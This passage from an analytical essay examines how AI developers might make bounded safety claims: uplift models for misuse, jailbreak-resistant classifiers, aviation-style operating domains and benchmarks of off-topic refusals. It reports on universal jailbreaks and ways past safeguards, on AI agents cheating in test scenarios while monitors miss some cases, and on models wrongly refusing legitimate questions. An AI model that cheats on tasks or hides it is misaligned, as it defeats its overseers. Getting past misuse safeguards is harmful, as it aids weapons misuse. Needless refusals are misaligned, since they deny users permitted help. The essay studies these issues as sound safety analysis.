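| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.14% | 2.45% | 0.6% |

Expected deaths are 14 a year with no assistant, 245 with an unguarded assistant and 60 with a guarded one. The safeguards cut the uplift from 231 deaths a year to 46. If the developer had set its threshold for uplift at 50 deaths a year, it could release the model.

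A universal jailbreak changes this a great deal, because the attacker has to find it only once. An attacker who needs 100 hours to find one loses two and a half working weeks, and after that each answer takes no further jailbreaking effort. Interpolating between the figures in the table gives an uplift of about 170 deaths a year, so 100 hours of resistance would achieve rather little. If someone posts the jailbreak online, other attackers avoid even that delay.

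For this reason, Clymer and colleagues combine the classifiers with other safeguards. Their hypothetical developer checks customers' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains the classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. An attacker then has to repeat the effort of getting past the safeguards. The developer also keeps testing after release and promises to bring the risk back down within a month if it is approaching the threshold, by restricting access if necessary.

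Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month response time is arbitrary, but their model can be used to test whether it is short enough. In their simulation, all the safeguards suddenly fail, and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to use what they learn. If the harm needed only a few days, a promise to respond within a month would be useless. They leave such cases as an open problem.

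They also call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. If experts' estimates of how many people will try differ by a factor of ten, so will the model's result. The model is still more useful than a count of hours alone, because a critic can see which number to dispute.

### Releases that depended on the safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5, for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and run infrastructure. When Fable's safeguards detect a request on certain topics, a weaker model answers instead, a fallback much like a carmaker's. The company set the safeguards cautiously, and *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. The 0.05% in the January paper covered only weapons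 and counted exchanges rather than sessions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest how much more often safeguards can interrupt ordinary users when they cover a wider list of harms.

The US government restricted Fable days after its release (AI Safety Newsletter, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*). A jailbreak had prompted the restrictions. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that both models were back by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases".

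A claim that a system blocks 99% of attacks should also specify the attacker's effort. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through. The 99% figure would then mean little without account bans or some other limit on repeated attempts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, shows how the company matches safeguards to capability. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It therefore kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic accepted a wider safety margin in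 that area, which means blocking some harmless requests. The company had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", a statement that specifies the severity but not the length of the search.

When Anthropic released version 5.2 on 9 November, it wrote in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it could offer Fable to all users because of the model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

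Three weeks later, such a claim delayed releases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

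The uplift model explains this. Suppose a new model doubled every chance of success in the example's unguarded column while the classifiers stayed as good as before. Expected deaths with the guarded assistant would rise from 60 to 120, and the uplift from 46 to 106, more than twice the threshold. Safeguards that are adequate for one model can therefore be inadequate for a more capable one, even if they work equally well.

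Outsiders have a harder time learning what the standard was, because the explanation Johnson quotes gives no number of hours and no limit on failures. The company that judged the release would also earn money from it. The pause is good evidence that Anthropic takes its claim seriously enough to lose sales over it, but weak evidence about whether the classifiers already guarding Fable 5.2 are strong enough.

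### Next year's attackers

The most obvious objection is that effort measured today may be a poor guide to the effort attackers will need a year from now. The footnote about experts with automated tools already suggests this. As such tools improve, a task that now takes a skilled person 100 hours may take a novice an afternoon.

A model also faces more attackers after release. If 10,000 people each spend ten spare hours trying to break a popular model, that is 100,000 hours, about 27 times as many as in the whole public demonstration. If just one of them succeeds and posts the result, others can use it.

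Defenders can reply that a claim may have an expiry date, just as a safe's rating depends on the tools of its day. Clymer and colleagues in effect renew their claim continuously, since their testers keep working after release, search the internet for new jailbreaks and can buy them on the black market. They forecast risk only one month ahead. I think this is a good answer for harms that take months to prepare, if the testers keep pace with attackers, but a poor one for harms that take days, which may include some cyberattacks.

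The claim also no longer holds if people get access to the model another way. Clymer and colleagues consider only assistants that people use through the developer's own service. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without any classifier.

### Harms that nobody listed

Ten questions about weapons don't test whether safeguards prevent fraud, or stop a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal teenager. In the 2025 test, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so a developer could make its safeguards look much better by choosing different questions, even without intending to mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly complained that nobody had explained the choice of hazards in the Seoul Commitments.

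Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers limit the problem by testing tasks that are especially easy for an attacker or especially similar to innocent ones. If testers cannot get help with the easiest task in a class, they probably cannot get help with the others. This extends the claim to the rest of the class, but other classes need their own claims, which the York engineers would add from each deployment's safety case.

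Wrongful refusals are also a harm, and a claim that counts only dangerous answers gives developers an incentive to make their models refuse too much. An average refusal rate can also hide which users are most affected. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in wrongful refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so it would affect chemistry students most. A bounded claim could include a limit on wrongful refusals, preferably with a separate limit for the groups most affected.

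Anthropic has responded by letting some users past the safeguards. Biomedical researchers and security specialists can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes. This is sensible, but it means the company no longer leaves the uses entirely open. For the most dangerous subjects, it asks who the user is and what they want to do. These are the kinds of conditions Khlaaf would include in an operational design domain.

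### Safety cases written after the model

The sharpest criticism from Feakins and colleagues, the York engineers, is that safety cases for frontier AI mostly start with a finished model and are used to decide whether the company may release it. The model then counts as safe because its developer has looked for problems and found none. A case begun during development, as in aviation, could still change the design.

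Feakins and colleagues think this undermines the reason for borrowing the method. Researchers recommend safety cases for AI because the method has worked in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. If only the name carries over, that record does not support using safety cases for AI, and the researchers should call their work evidence presented at deployment.

They also object to how some of the arguments are structured. One published example about cyberattacks places evidence directly beneath a claim without explaining why it supports the claim. The misuse case by Clymer and colleagues is open to a similar complaint, because several of its claims rest on "expert assessment" and little else. Feakins and colleagues add that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases separate from security cases. A claim about jailbreaks concerns deliberate attackers, so it arguably belongs in a security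 case.

Part of this criticism does not apply to Clymer and colleagues, who devote much of their case to what happens after release. It has more force for the period before release. Clymer and colleagues assume a model that already has dangerous abilities and ask how to contain them, whereas Feakins and colleagues would also ask whether the developer could have trained the model without them. In the invented example, halving the chances of success with the unguarded model would reduce the uplift from 46 deaths to 16, even with the same classifiers. Developers would have to weigh this reduction against the loss to legitimate researchers, and they can do so only before or during training.

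A company facing a release decision next week can't go back and do that, but it still needs to know whether its safeguards work. Feakins and colleagues accept that the tests could be an important part of evaluating such systems, but they reject a case that consists only of tests.

Another Anthropic decision in November 2026 was closer to what they want. Separately from the pause on releases, the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to protect its weights better and improve its alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory. A safety case in the York sense would record the hazards that led to such a delay and what the company had to see before training could begin.

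## Whether the operating conditions of a language model can be described and covered by tests

Engineers must describe the conditions a machine learning system will meet in an aircraft before they train it, and the York engineers would like AI developers to do the same. Aviation also has some of the most detailed methods outside driving for checking that tests cover those conditions. Most of these methods rely on measurable quantities, such as altitude and speed, whereas a language model receives text.

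### What EASA asks for

In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to describe an operational domain for the whole system, such as the altitudes and weather in which it will fly, and a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the machine-learning component inside it. Engineers use the ODD to choose training data and to monitor the data that reaches the component in service.

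The test data have to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Completeness means that the data include every relevant combination of conditions, and representativeness means that conditions appear about as often as the ODD specifies.

In conventional flight software, engineers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They cannot do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from data. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's latest draft, the agency treats the declared domains as a "proxy" for this tracing. An engineer cannot identify the rule behind an output, but can show that the output occurred in conditions the designers had planned for.

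This guidance is not yet binding. The 2024 paper covers only models that developers freeze before approval, and it excludes reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to train chatbots. EASA also said it would at first keep machine learning out of the most safety-critical functions. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU AI Act. EASA (2026) then published a third version of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present, and set a comment deadline of 12 August.

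Language models are peripheral to this work. In September, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that it would discuss them as an emerging technology at a conference. According to mefby, the new draft cautiously allows for off-the-shelf language models, with strict limits on how critical their function can be, but artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". EASA's position is therefore close to Khlaaf's weaker conclusion, that people can assess a general model only in a particular role.

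### Describing a domain through its data

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts ODD parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe the surroundings, operational ones describe what the aircraft is doing, and system health parameters specify which faults and how much wear the component must tolerate.

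In one example, the designers of a component used during take-off declare that it will operate at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. They have too little data on take-offs from below sea level, so they restrict the trained model to sea level and higher. The rest of the component has to recognise airfields below sea level and handle them without the model.

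Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 at take-off. Designers who declare that speed as the limit may have meant to exclude these aircraft, or they may have missed a requirement and need to raise the limit to, say, Mach 0.5. Engineers can discover this kind of mistake in service by comparing recorded speeds with the declared limit.

A missing parameter is harder to discover. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that fall inside the ODD as written but would fall outside it if the designers had included another parameter. The pharmacy assistant could easily receive such a question from a pregnant customer. If she types in English about a listed medicine, her question meets every declared condition, but the safe answer for her may be different. No check against those conditions would flag her question, because pregnancy is not one of them.

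Kaakai and colleagues also require correct behaviour at the domain's edges and corners, such as the highest permitted speed at the lowest permitted altitude. Testers can find these points from the limits of each parameter. They can test a language model at its maximum conversation length in the same way, but topics have no highest or lowest value.

### Drawing the boundary from recorded data

Engineers may be unable to list the conditions in advance, especially when many of them interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead derive the ODD from records of past operation. They give every recorded condition a bell-shaped score that is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 further away. For a new condition x, they combine the scores from all N records:

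α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two records give condition x scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and the others give it scores near zero, its combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues use held-out records to choose the threshold so that it wrongly excludes only about 10% of conditions like those on record.

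The method was tested on two experimental systems that help aircraft avoid collisions, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. It used about 622,000 recorded conditions for the vertical system and 386,000 for the horizontal one, and its results on a million new conditions for each were checked against the known operational design domain (ODD). More than 99% of the conditions it placed inside the ODD belonged there. But it identified only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domain.

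A chatbot company has plenty of records, so it could try something similar with its users' conversations. It would first have to turn each conversation into a list of numbers, probably with another neural network. Christensen and colleagues avoided trained detectors because a detector would need its own safety evidence and ODD.

The larger difficulty is that the method derives the ODD from where data are dense, so the ODD can include unsafe conditions, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge. If thousands of users had tried the same jailbreak last month, an ODD derived from that month's conversations would include it. The method partly addresses Khlaaf's complaint that general models have too many applications to assess, because a company could describe how people use its model without listing the uses. But the company would still have to find out whether the model behaves well in them.

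### Counting combinations

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) try to make EASA's completeness requirement measurable. They divide each parameter into ranges and count every combination of ranges. A combination is covered if at least one test falls inside it. Their case study is the vertical collision system, which has five parameters.

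| Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five parameters | 55,296,000 |
| After fixing the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed | 192,000 |
| After dropping encounters that cannot lead to a near collision or are moving apart | 76,416 |
| Combinations that the existing data reached | 2,001 |

Physical limits justify much of the reduction from 192,000 to 76,416. The aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second. If the other aircraft is flying level and will pass in ten seconds, the vertical gap can close by at most about 533 feet. A near collision here means a vertical gap under 100 feet, so encounters that start more than 633 feet apart vertically are not dangerous and don't need testing.

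The data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2.6% of the relevant combinations. The researchers had recorded the data for another purpose, and many rows describe nearly identical moments. The method also lists the missing combinations, which testers can turn into new simulations. Stefani and colleagues stress that testing a combination once does not guarantee that the system behaves correctly there.

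Filling the combinations does not make the data representative either. In a companion paper, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, examine the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. The data reached about 90% of the altitude ranges, but most of the rows had the aircraft within 500 feet of each other, while the intended distribution spread much more widely. The researchers measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

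D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where P(x) is the intended share of cases in range x and Q(x) is the share in the data. A perfect match gives 0, and they treat anything from 0.5 upwards as a failure. The altitude data scored 1.04. On another measure, Cramér's V, the same data rated "good", and EASA sets no pass mark for either.

The divergence works equally well for categories of text. Suppose the pharmacy expects 70% of questions to be about doses, 20% about combinations of medicines and 10% about symptoms, but its testers' questions are split 97%, 2% and 1%. The tests cover all three categories, but the divergence is 0.46, which the researchers would call poor. Most of it comes from the questions about combinations, so the testers know to write more of those next.

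Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Ten attributes with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. EASA's guidance anticipates a weaker standard, in which tests cover every pair of values from different attributes. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 25 pairs of values, for a total of 1,125. Each test covers 45 of these, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all.

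Some failures occur only when three conditions combine. There are 15,000 possible triples, and 40 tests can cover at most 4,800 of them. A few dozen tests also give almost no information about failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate for a given pair of values is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 trials of that pair without a failure. If the tests are balanced, each pair appears in one test in 25, so this takes 75,000 tests. Showing it for all 1,125 pairs at once, with the same overall confidence, takes about 250,000. That many track tests would take a car developer a long time, but a chatbot developer could automate 250,000 short conversations if it had a reliable way to judge the answers.

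Counting prompts is not useful unless they are grouped by attributes. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take (10⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, forms. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ made sense, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible prompts. Dividing all 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts among 9,765,625 combinations of attributes still leaves an average of about 10⁴⁹³ in each.

The number of prompts in a combination would matter less if the model responded to them in similar ways. In the collision system, one combination covers 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet a minute of vertical speed and one second of time, so the encounters inside it are nearly the same. Two questions about the same medicine, in the same language and of the same length, can differ in meaning because one contains the word "not". Stefani and colleagues warn that even in their setting a network may represent similar inputs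 very differently. Their method also leaves out purely categorical parameters, such as topic, unless engineers can order the values meaningfully.

### Attributes for a language model

A developer who wants to declare a domain for a language model therefore needs attributes that stand in for the text. Aviation offers some candidates. EASA asks applicants to list the end users, with their roles and expected expertise, and the tasks that each will perform with the system. It calls the full set of tasks that a person may hand to the AI the "allocation scheme". For example, the scheme for a system that manages altitude might let it set the thrust and move the flaps but give it no access to anything else.

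Proposals for AI agents have begun to take a similar form. For example, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* suggests a mission and behaviour envelope for each role. Such descriptions are hard to write even in aviation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls defining the domain a key remaining challenge because EASA gives only limited guidance on it.

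The table applies these ideas to the pharmacy assistant, with illustrative values.

| Attribute | Permitted values | How the pharmacy measures it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 200 listed medicines | A classifier reads the question | Questions can hide their purpose |
| Language | English | Language detector | Customers mix languages |
| User | Adult customer | Tick box | Anyone can tick it |
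| Length | Up to ten messages | Counter | Reveals little about content |
| Documents read | The chain's own leaflets | List of files | Somebody may edit a leaflet |
| Tools | Leaflet search | Software settings | Settings can change |
| Permitted actions | Answer, or pass to a pharmacist | Access controls outside the model | Answers can themselves do harm |
| System health | Tested model version, dose monitor running | Version label, status checks | Supplier may update the model under the same label |

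ISO's rules for cars require an objective way to measure each attribute, and half of the attributes on this list come close to meeting that requirement. The pharmacy chooses the documents, tools and actions, and it can count messages exactly. These attributes also let testers rule out some cases, as the collision researchers did using physics. If the assistant has no connection to the payment system, it cannot charge a customer, whatever the customer types, so testers can leave out every conversation that would end in a wrong charge. They can make few such exclusions for an agent that can browse the web and send email.

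Khlaaf's categories put more weight on the field of use and the people involved, which are the attributes a pharmacy can measure least well. The text of a conversation mostly doesn't reveal a customer's age, knowledge or intentions. Identifying the topic from the text takes judgement, and small errors can make a coverage report very misleading. Suppose testers collect 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are about overdoses. A classifier recognises 97 of these but also puts 3% of the others in the same category, which adds 2,997. The report would show 3,094 tests about overdoses. If none failed, testers would claim a failure rate below about 0.1% on that subject, when the 97 real tests only justify claiming a rate below about 3%.

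A narrow deployment can avoid some of this, because testers can write the questions themselves. The pharmacy's 200 medicines form 19,900 pairs, so the chain could test a question about every pair, worded in ten ways, with 199,000 automated conversations. Ten answers without a failure would still leave an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate for that pair. The chain would have to argue that the assistant reads every leaflet in much the same way, or rely on its dose monitor. This favours the York view that the claim should be made for each deployment, since a developer that sells to everyone has no such list of medicines to start from.

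### Whether the attributes predict failure

A measurable attribute is useful in a declaration only if the failure rate depends on it. Suppose the assistant fails on 40 of 10,000 test questions. If the testers split the questions by length and find about four failures per thousand at every length, a limit on length would not strengthen the claim. But if 30 of the failures are among the 1,000 questions that mention two or more medicines, the failure rate is 3% for those questions and 0.11% for the rest. The pharmacy could then send such questions to a pharmacist and make a much stronger claim about the others.

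With 1,125 pairs of values and only 40 failures, a few pairs are bound to look bad by chance, so testers should confirm any pattern on new questions before they redraw the domain.

Some evidence suggests that topic alone is too coarse to describe a model's operating conditions. In Anthropic's 2025 test, every forbidden question concerned weapons, yet testers got answers to the easiest far more often than to the hardest. A developer who declared "weapons" as one value of a topic attribute would have averaged over this difference. This is a problem for the view that a developer can limit a claim to one kind of harm, although Clymer and colleagues' advice to test the easiest tasks in each class reduces it.

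For agents, the number of actions in a task is a promising attribute because it is easy to count and each action is another chance to make a serious mistake. If each action had an independent 0.1% chance of one, a task with ten actions would go wrong about 1% of the time and one with 200 about 18% of the time. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, while other mistakes lead to more, so the developer would have to measure how the failure rate changes with the number of actions. It could then declare a maximum number of actions between human checks, with a maximum failure rate for each length.

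Some failures will be unrelated to any declared attribute. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have passed the checks on language, length and tools in the pharmacy's table, and failed only the check on the model's version. Limiting a domain to a tested version doesn't show whether the testers forgot to test for flattery.

### What a rate over 25 scenarios claims

Many public test results define the domain by a list of scenarios rather than by attributes. For example, a testing firm might run five AI agents through 25 scenarios and publish how often each one cheats.

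| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8% |
| Model B | 4.1% |
| Model C | 8.0% |
| Model D | 50.9% |
| Model E | 62.8% |

Strictly, the 0.8% describes Model A in those 25 scenarios, with the tools and instructions the firm gave it. The domain is clear, and another tester with the same scenarios could check the figure. Anyone who wants to apply it to other tasks has to explain why those tasks resemble the 25 scenarios.

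An average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. If every scenario has the same number of runs, a rate of 0.8% could mean that the model cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. In the second case, a company whose work resembles that one scenario should expect the 20% rate. A high average limits how concentrated the cheating can be. Model E must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, since cheating in every run of 15 scenarios would give only 60%.

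Suppose a model never cheats in 25 test scenarios, however many times testers run each one. If the scenarios are a random sample of the tasks a company cares about, then by the rule of three the model could still cheat consistently in up to about 12% of those tasks. Running the same 25 scenarios more times would not lower this bound, but adding new ones would. Scenarios designed to tempt a model are not a random sample, so the rate of cheating in them does not estimate how often the model cheats in ordinary work.

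The result also depends on who or what labels a run as cheating. In its own evaluations, the UK AI Security Institute counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An automated language-model monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and labels each run. The institute checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor caught only 80% of cheating, a measured rate of 4.1% would mean a true rate of about 5.1%. Missed cases would not change the order of the models unless the monitor were much worse at catching some of them, for instance because they hid their cheating better.

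Results like these would be good evidence that the models differ, because all of them faced the same scenarios and the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. They would also support the view that testers can make useful claims about one kind of misbehaviour without knowing every use of a model. They would be weaker evidence that any particular rate is a property of the model. If the firm added five scenarios in which both Model A and Model E cheated half the time, Model A's rate would rise from 0.8% to 9.0% and Model E's would fall from 62.8% to 60.7%. The ratio between them would drop from nearly 80 to about 7, although neither model had changed.

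## Whether a general-purpose model can be kept inside a declared domain

The pharmacy chain can declare that its assistant answers adults' questions in English about 200 medicines, but the declaration does not stop a customer from asking how much of a medicine to give a dog. For the claim to hold, the service has to recognise that the question is outside the domain and respond safely.

Bloomfield and Rushby state that engineers may assure a car's system only for certain ODDs, provided that it disengages everywhere else. The car's sensors must then also determine whether the car is inside a permitted domain, and the engineers must show that the sensors do this accurately enough.

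How accurate is enough depends on what follows a miss. Suppose 5% of the pharmacy's questions fall outside the domain, and the assistant gives a dangerous answer to one in ten of those it fails to recognise. The chain's limit is one forbidden answer per 100,000 questions. If it allots half of that to this cause, the share m of outside questions that the detector misses must satisfy

0.05 × m × 0.1 ≤ 0.000005, so m ≤ 0.001

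The detector may therefore miss one outside question in 1,000. By the rule of three, the chain needs about 3,000 outside questions without a miss to support that figure, and they have to resemble the ones customers ask.

### Micro-ODDs

Bloomfield and Rushby would surround an AI with simpler components, including a conventionally engineered guard that can override it. They do not count the guard as assured if it relies on the AI's perception of the surroundings, because a single perception error would then affect both.

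A guard simple enough to assure may step in too often or too crudely, for example by braking hard for no reason. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest several guards, each for a narrow set of circumstances that they call a micro-ODD. In slow traffic, the guard could be a forward-looking radar connected to the emergency brake. On a motorway, where the car has to look further ahead, the guard could use cameras with non-AI image processing and slow the car down. A separate detector recognises the current micro-ODD and selects the guard. Engineers still have to assure this detector, but its task is simple enough that it might not need AI.

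The pharmacy could copy the design. It would check answers about doses with its dose monitor, check answers about two medicines against a table of forbidden combinations, and send the rest to a pharmacist. An ordinary program could choose among the three by searching each question for the names of listed medicines. This would work for "Can I take ibuprofen with aspirin?" but not for "Can I take ibuprofen with the little white ones from my doctor?" Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a language model usually cannot determine the context without using AI itself.

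### Run-time monitors in aircraft

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) are building monitors that check an aircraft's conditions against its ODD during flight. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta (2025) treat a learned component as safe to use only when its surroundings match those in its training data. They write the ODD as a formal model in a format that ASAM developed for cars. They use this model to generate test scenarios, including some at the domain's edges, and to specify what the monitor must check. They then run the monitor in a simulator, based on a video game engine, that produces rain, snow, fog and changing daylight. These simulated tests don't measure the monitor's miss rate on a real aircraft.

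On a poster about the project, Torens and Gupta list possible parameters, such as a range of altitudes, a geographical boundary and a time of day between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. An aircraft can check all three with ordinary instruments. But the time of day matters mainly because it affects the light, and a thunderstorm at noon can make the runway look very different from the training images.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on camera-based landing, identifies a general problem. The limits engineers set for the whole system do not always match the limits of the component's training data. Engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, so there may be no complete list of conditions for the monitor to check.

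For the pharmacy, the text of a question is the equivalent of the camera image. The pharmacy cannot tell from message counters and version labels whether a new question resembles the ones in its tests.

### Ways of narrowing a language model

The easiest method is a system prompt, text the developer places before the user's messages, such as "Answer only questions about these medicines." Developers can also add a filter that checks each message, fine-tune the model to refuse requests outside the domain, or remove knowledge and tools from it.

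Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several of these methods on small models. In one experiment, they wanted a seven-billion-parameter model to do language tasks, such as summarising and judging the tone of reviews, and to refuse everything else. They trained it with examples of mathematical and programming requests to refuse, then tested it on those and on kinds of unwanted request not included in the training. All the methods kept the system prompt.

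| Method | Wanted requests refused | Unwanted requests refused, kinds in training | Unwanted requests refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on sample answers and refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training, which rewards the better of two replies | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal processing of unwanted requests | 10% | 100% | 79% |
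| Probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated wrongful refusals and worked well on the kinds of request covered in training. On new kinds it did worse than the system prompt alone, although results varied a lot between tasks. Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked better with more diverse examples of unwanted requests, and that as few as 128 examples were enough for most methods. A pharmacy can easily collect 128 examples, or 10,000, but the requests outside its domain are unlimited, so some customers will always ask for something the examples did not cover.

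A filter can check the conversation separately from the model. *Don't Shoot The Breeze* (2026) describes one for customer service that judges whether each new sentence, from the customer or the chatbot, continues the conversation. It is meant to catch, for example, a customer who stops discussing a refund to order a pizza, though a change of subject that large is easy to detect.

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tried to build a filter for out-of-domain requests using only text from inside the domain. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, they identified the ten most active features, which are patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then counted how often each feature in one layer followed each feature in the layer before. New text scores as out of domain if its sequence of features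 is rare by those counts.

This worked for distant subjects, and on several tests with closer subjects it was competitive with a strong existing method that requires a fine-tuned copy of the model. On a test with 150 narrowly defined customer requests, the smaller of the two models did much worse. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to the features being coarser than the requests, so that different requests activated many of the same features. The pharmacy has the same problem, because a question about a child's dose of paracetamol looks much like a question about an adult's.

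Taking away tools is the most dependable way to keep a general-purpose model inside its declared domain, because access controls outside the model can enforce it. Removing knowledge is much harder. A developer could train a model only on text about medicines, but it would be far less capable than one trained on almost everything. An assistant may also need some dangerous knowledge to do its job. For example, it has to know which doses are dangerous to warn customers about overdoses.

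### OffTopicEval

Many companies use a system prompt to give a general model a single job. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep to such a job. They wrote system prompts for 21 agents, including a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler. Each prompt set out the agent's role, what it could and could not do, rules for resisting manipulation, a standard reply to off-topic requests and examples.

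Each agent then received three kinds of question in English, Chinese and Hindi. In each language, it received 50 questions within its job and 3,351 unrelated factual exam questions. For the third kind, another language model rewrote the exam questions to look like part of the job while keeping the same content. For example, a geometry problem could become a question about fitting chairs into a clinic's waiting room.

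Lei and colleagues combine the results into one score. If A is the percentage of proper questions that the agent accepts and R is the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-topic questions, the score is

2AR / (A + R)

This average, the harmonic mean, is low if either number is low. The table gives some of the English results, as percentages except for the score.

| Model | Accepted proper questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised questions | Score |
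|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |

Mistral and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite have almost the same score, but they would fail a pharmacy in very different ways. Mistral refused more than a quarter of proper questions, while Flash-Lite answered nearly two-thirds of the disguised ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro met the pharmacy's illustrative target of one miss in 1,000 on plain questions, but it missed about one disguised question in 120 and refused one proper question in 19.

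The disguised questions may make the models look worse than they are. It is debatable whether a sum about chairs in the waiting room is off-topic for a clinic's assistant, and a helpful receptionist would probably answer it. The exam questions are also harmless. Lei and colleagues argue that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and treat this as a sign that its other safeguards might fail too. That inference is weak on its own, because a model that answers off-topic geometry questions could still refuse dangerous questions about overdoses.

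Their follow-up experiment is more worrying. They began a conversation with a human resources agent using a disguised question that the model had already answered, then asked more off-topic questions. Llama-3.3 refused 69% of disguised questions before this slip and 3% after it, while Mistral fell from 93% to 29%. A developer therefore cannot treat the questions in one conversation as independent trials. It would be sensible to start a new conversation whenever a filter catches an off-topic answer, so that the slip doesn't influence later answers.

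Reasoning step by step before answering had inconsistent effects. It lowered the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3's score from 72 to 34 but raised the 30-billion-parameter version's from 65 to 89.

Lei and colleagues also tried adding an instruction after each user message, telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. Llama-3.3's score rose from 54 to 95, and its acceptance of proper questions barely fell. The same instruction cut Flash-Lite's acceptance of proper questions from 97% to 57%, and in Hindi it cut Mistral's from 67% to 19%. Developers who adopt this fix have to test it on the model they use and in every language the domain includes.

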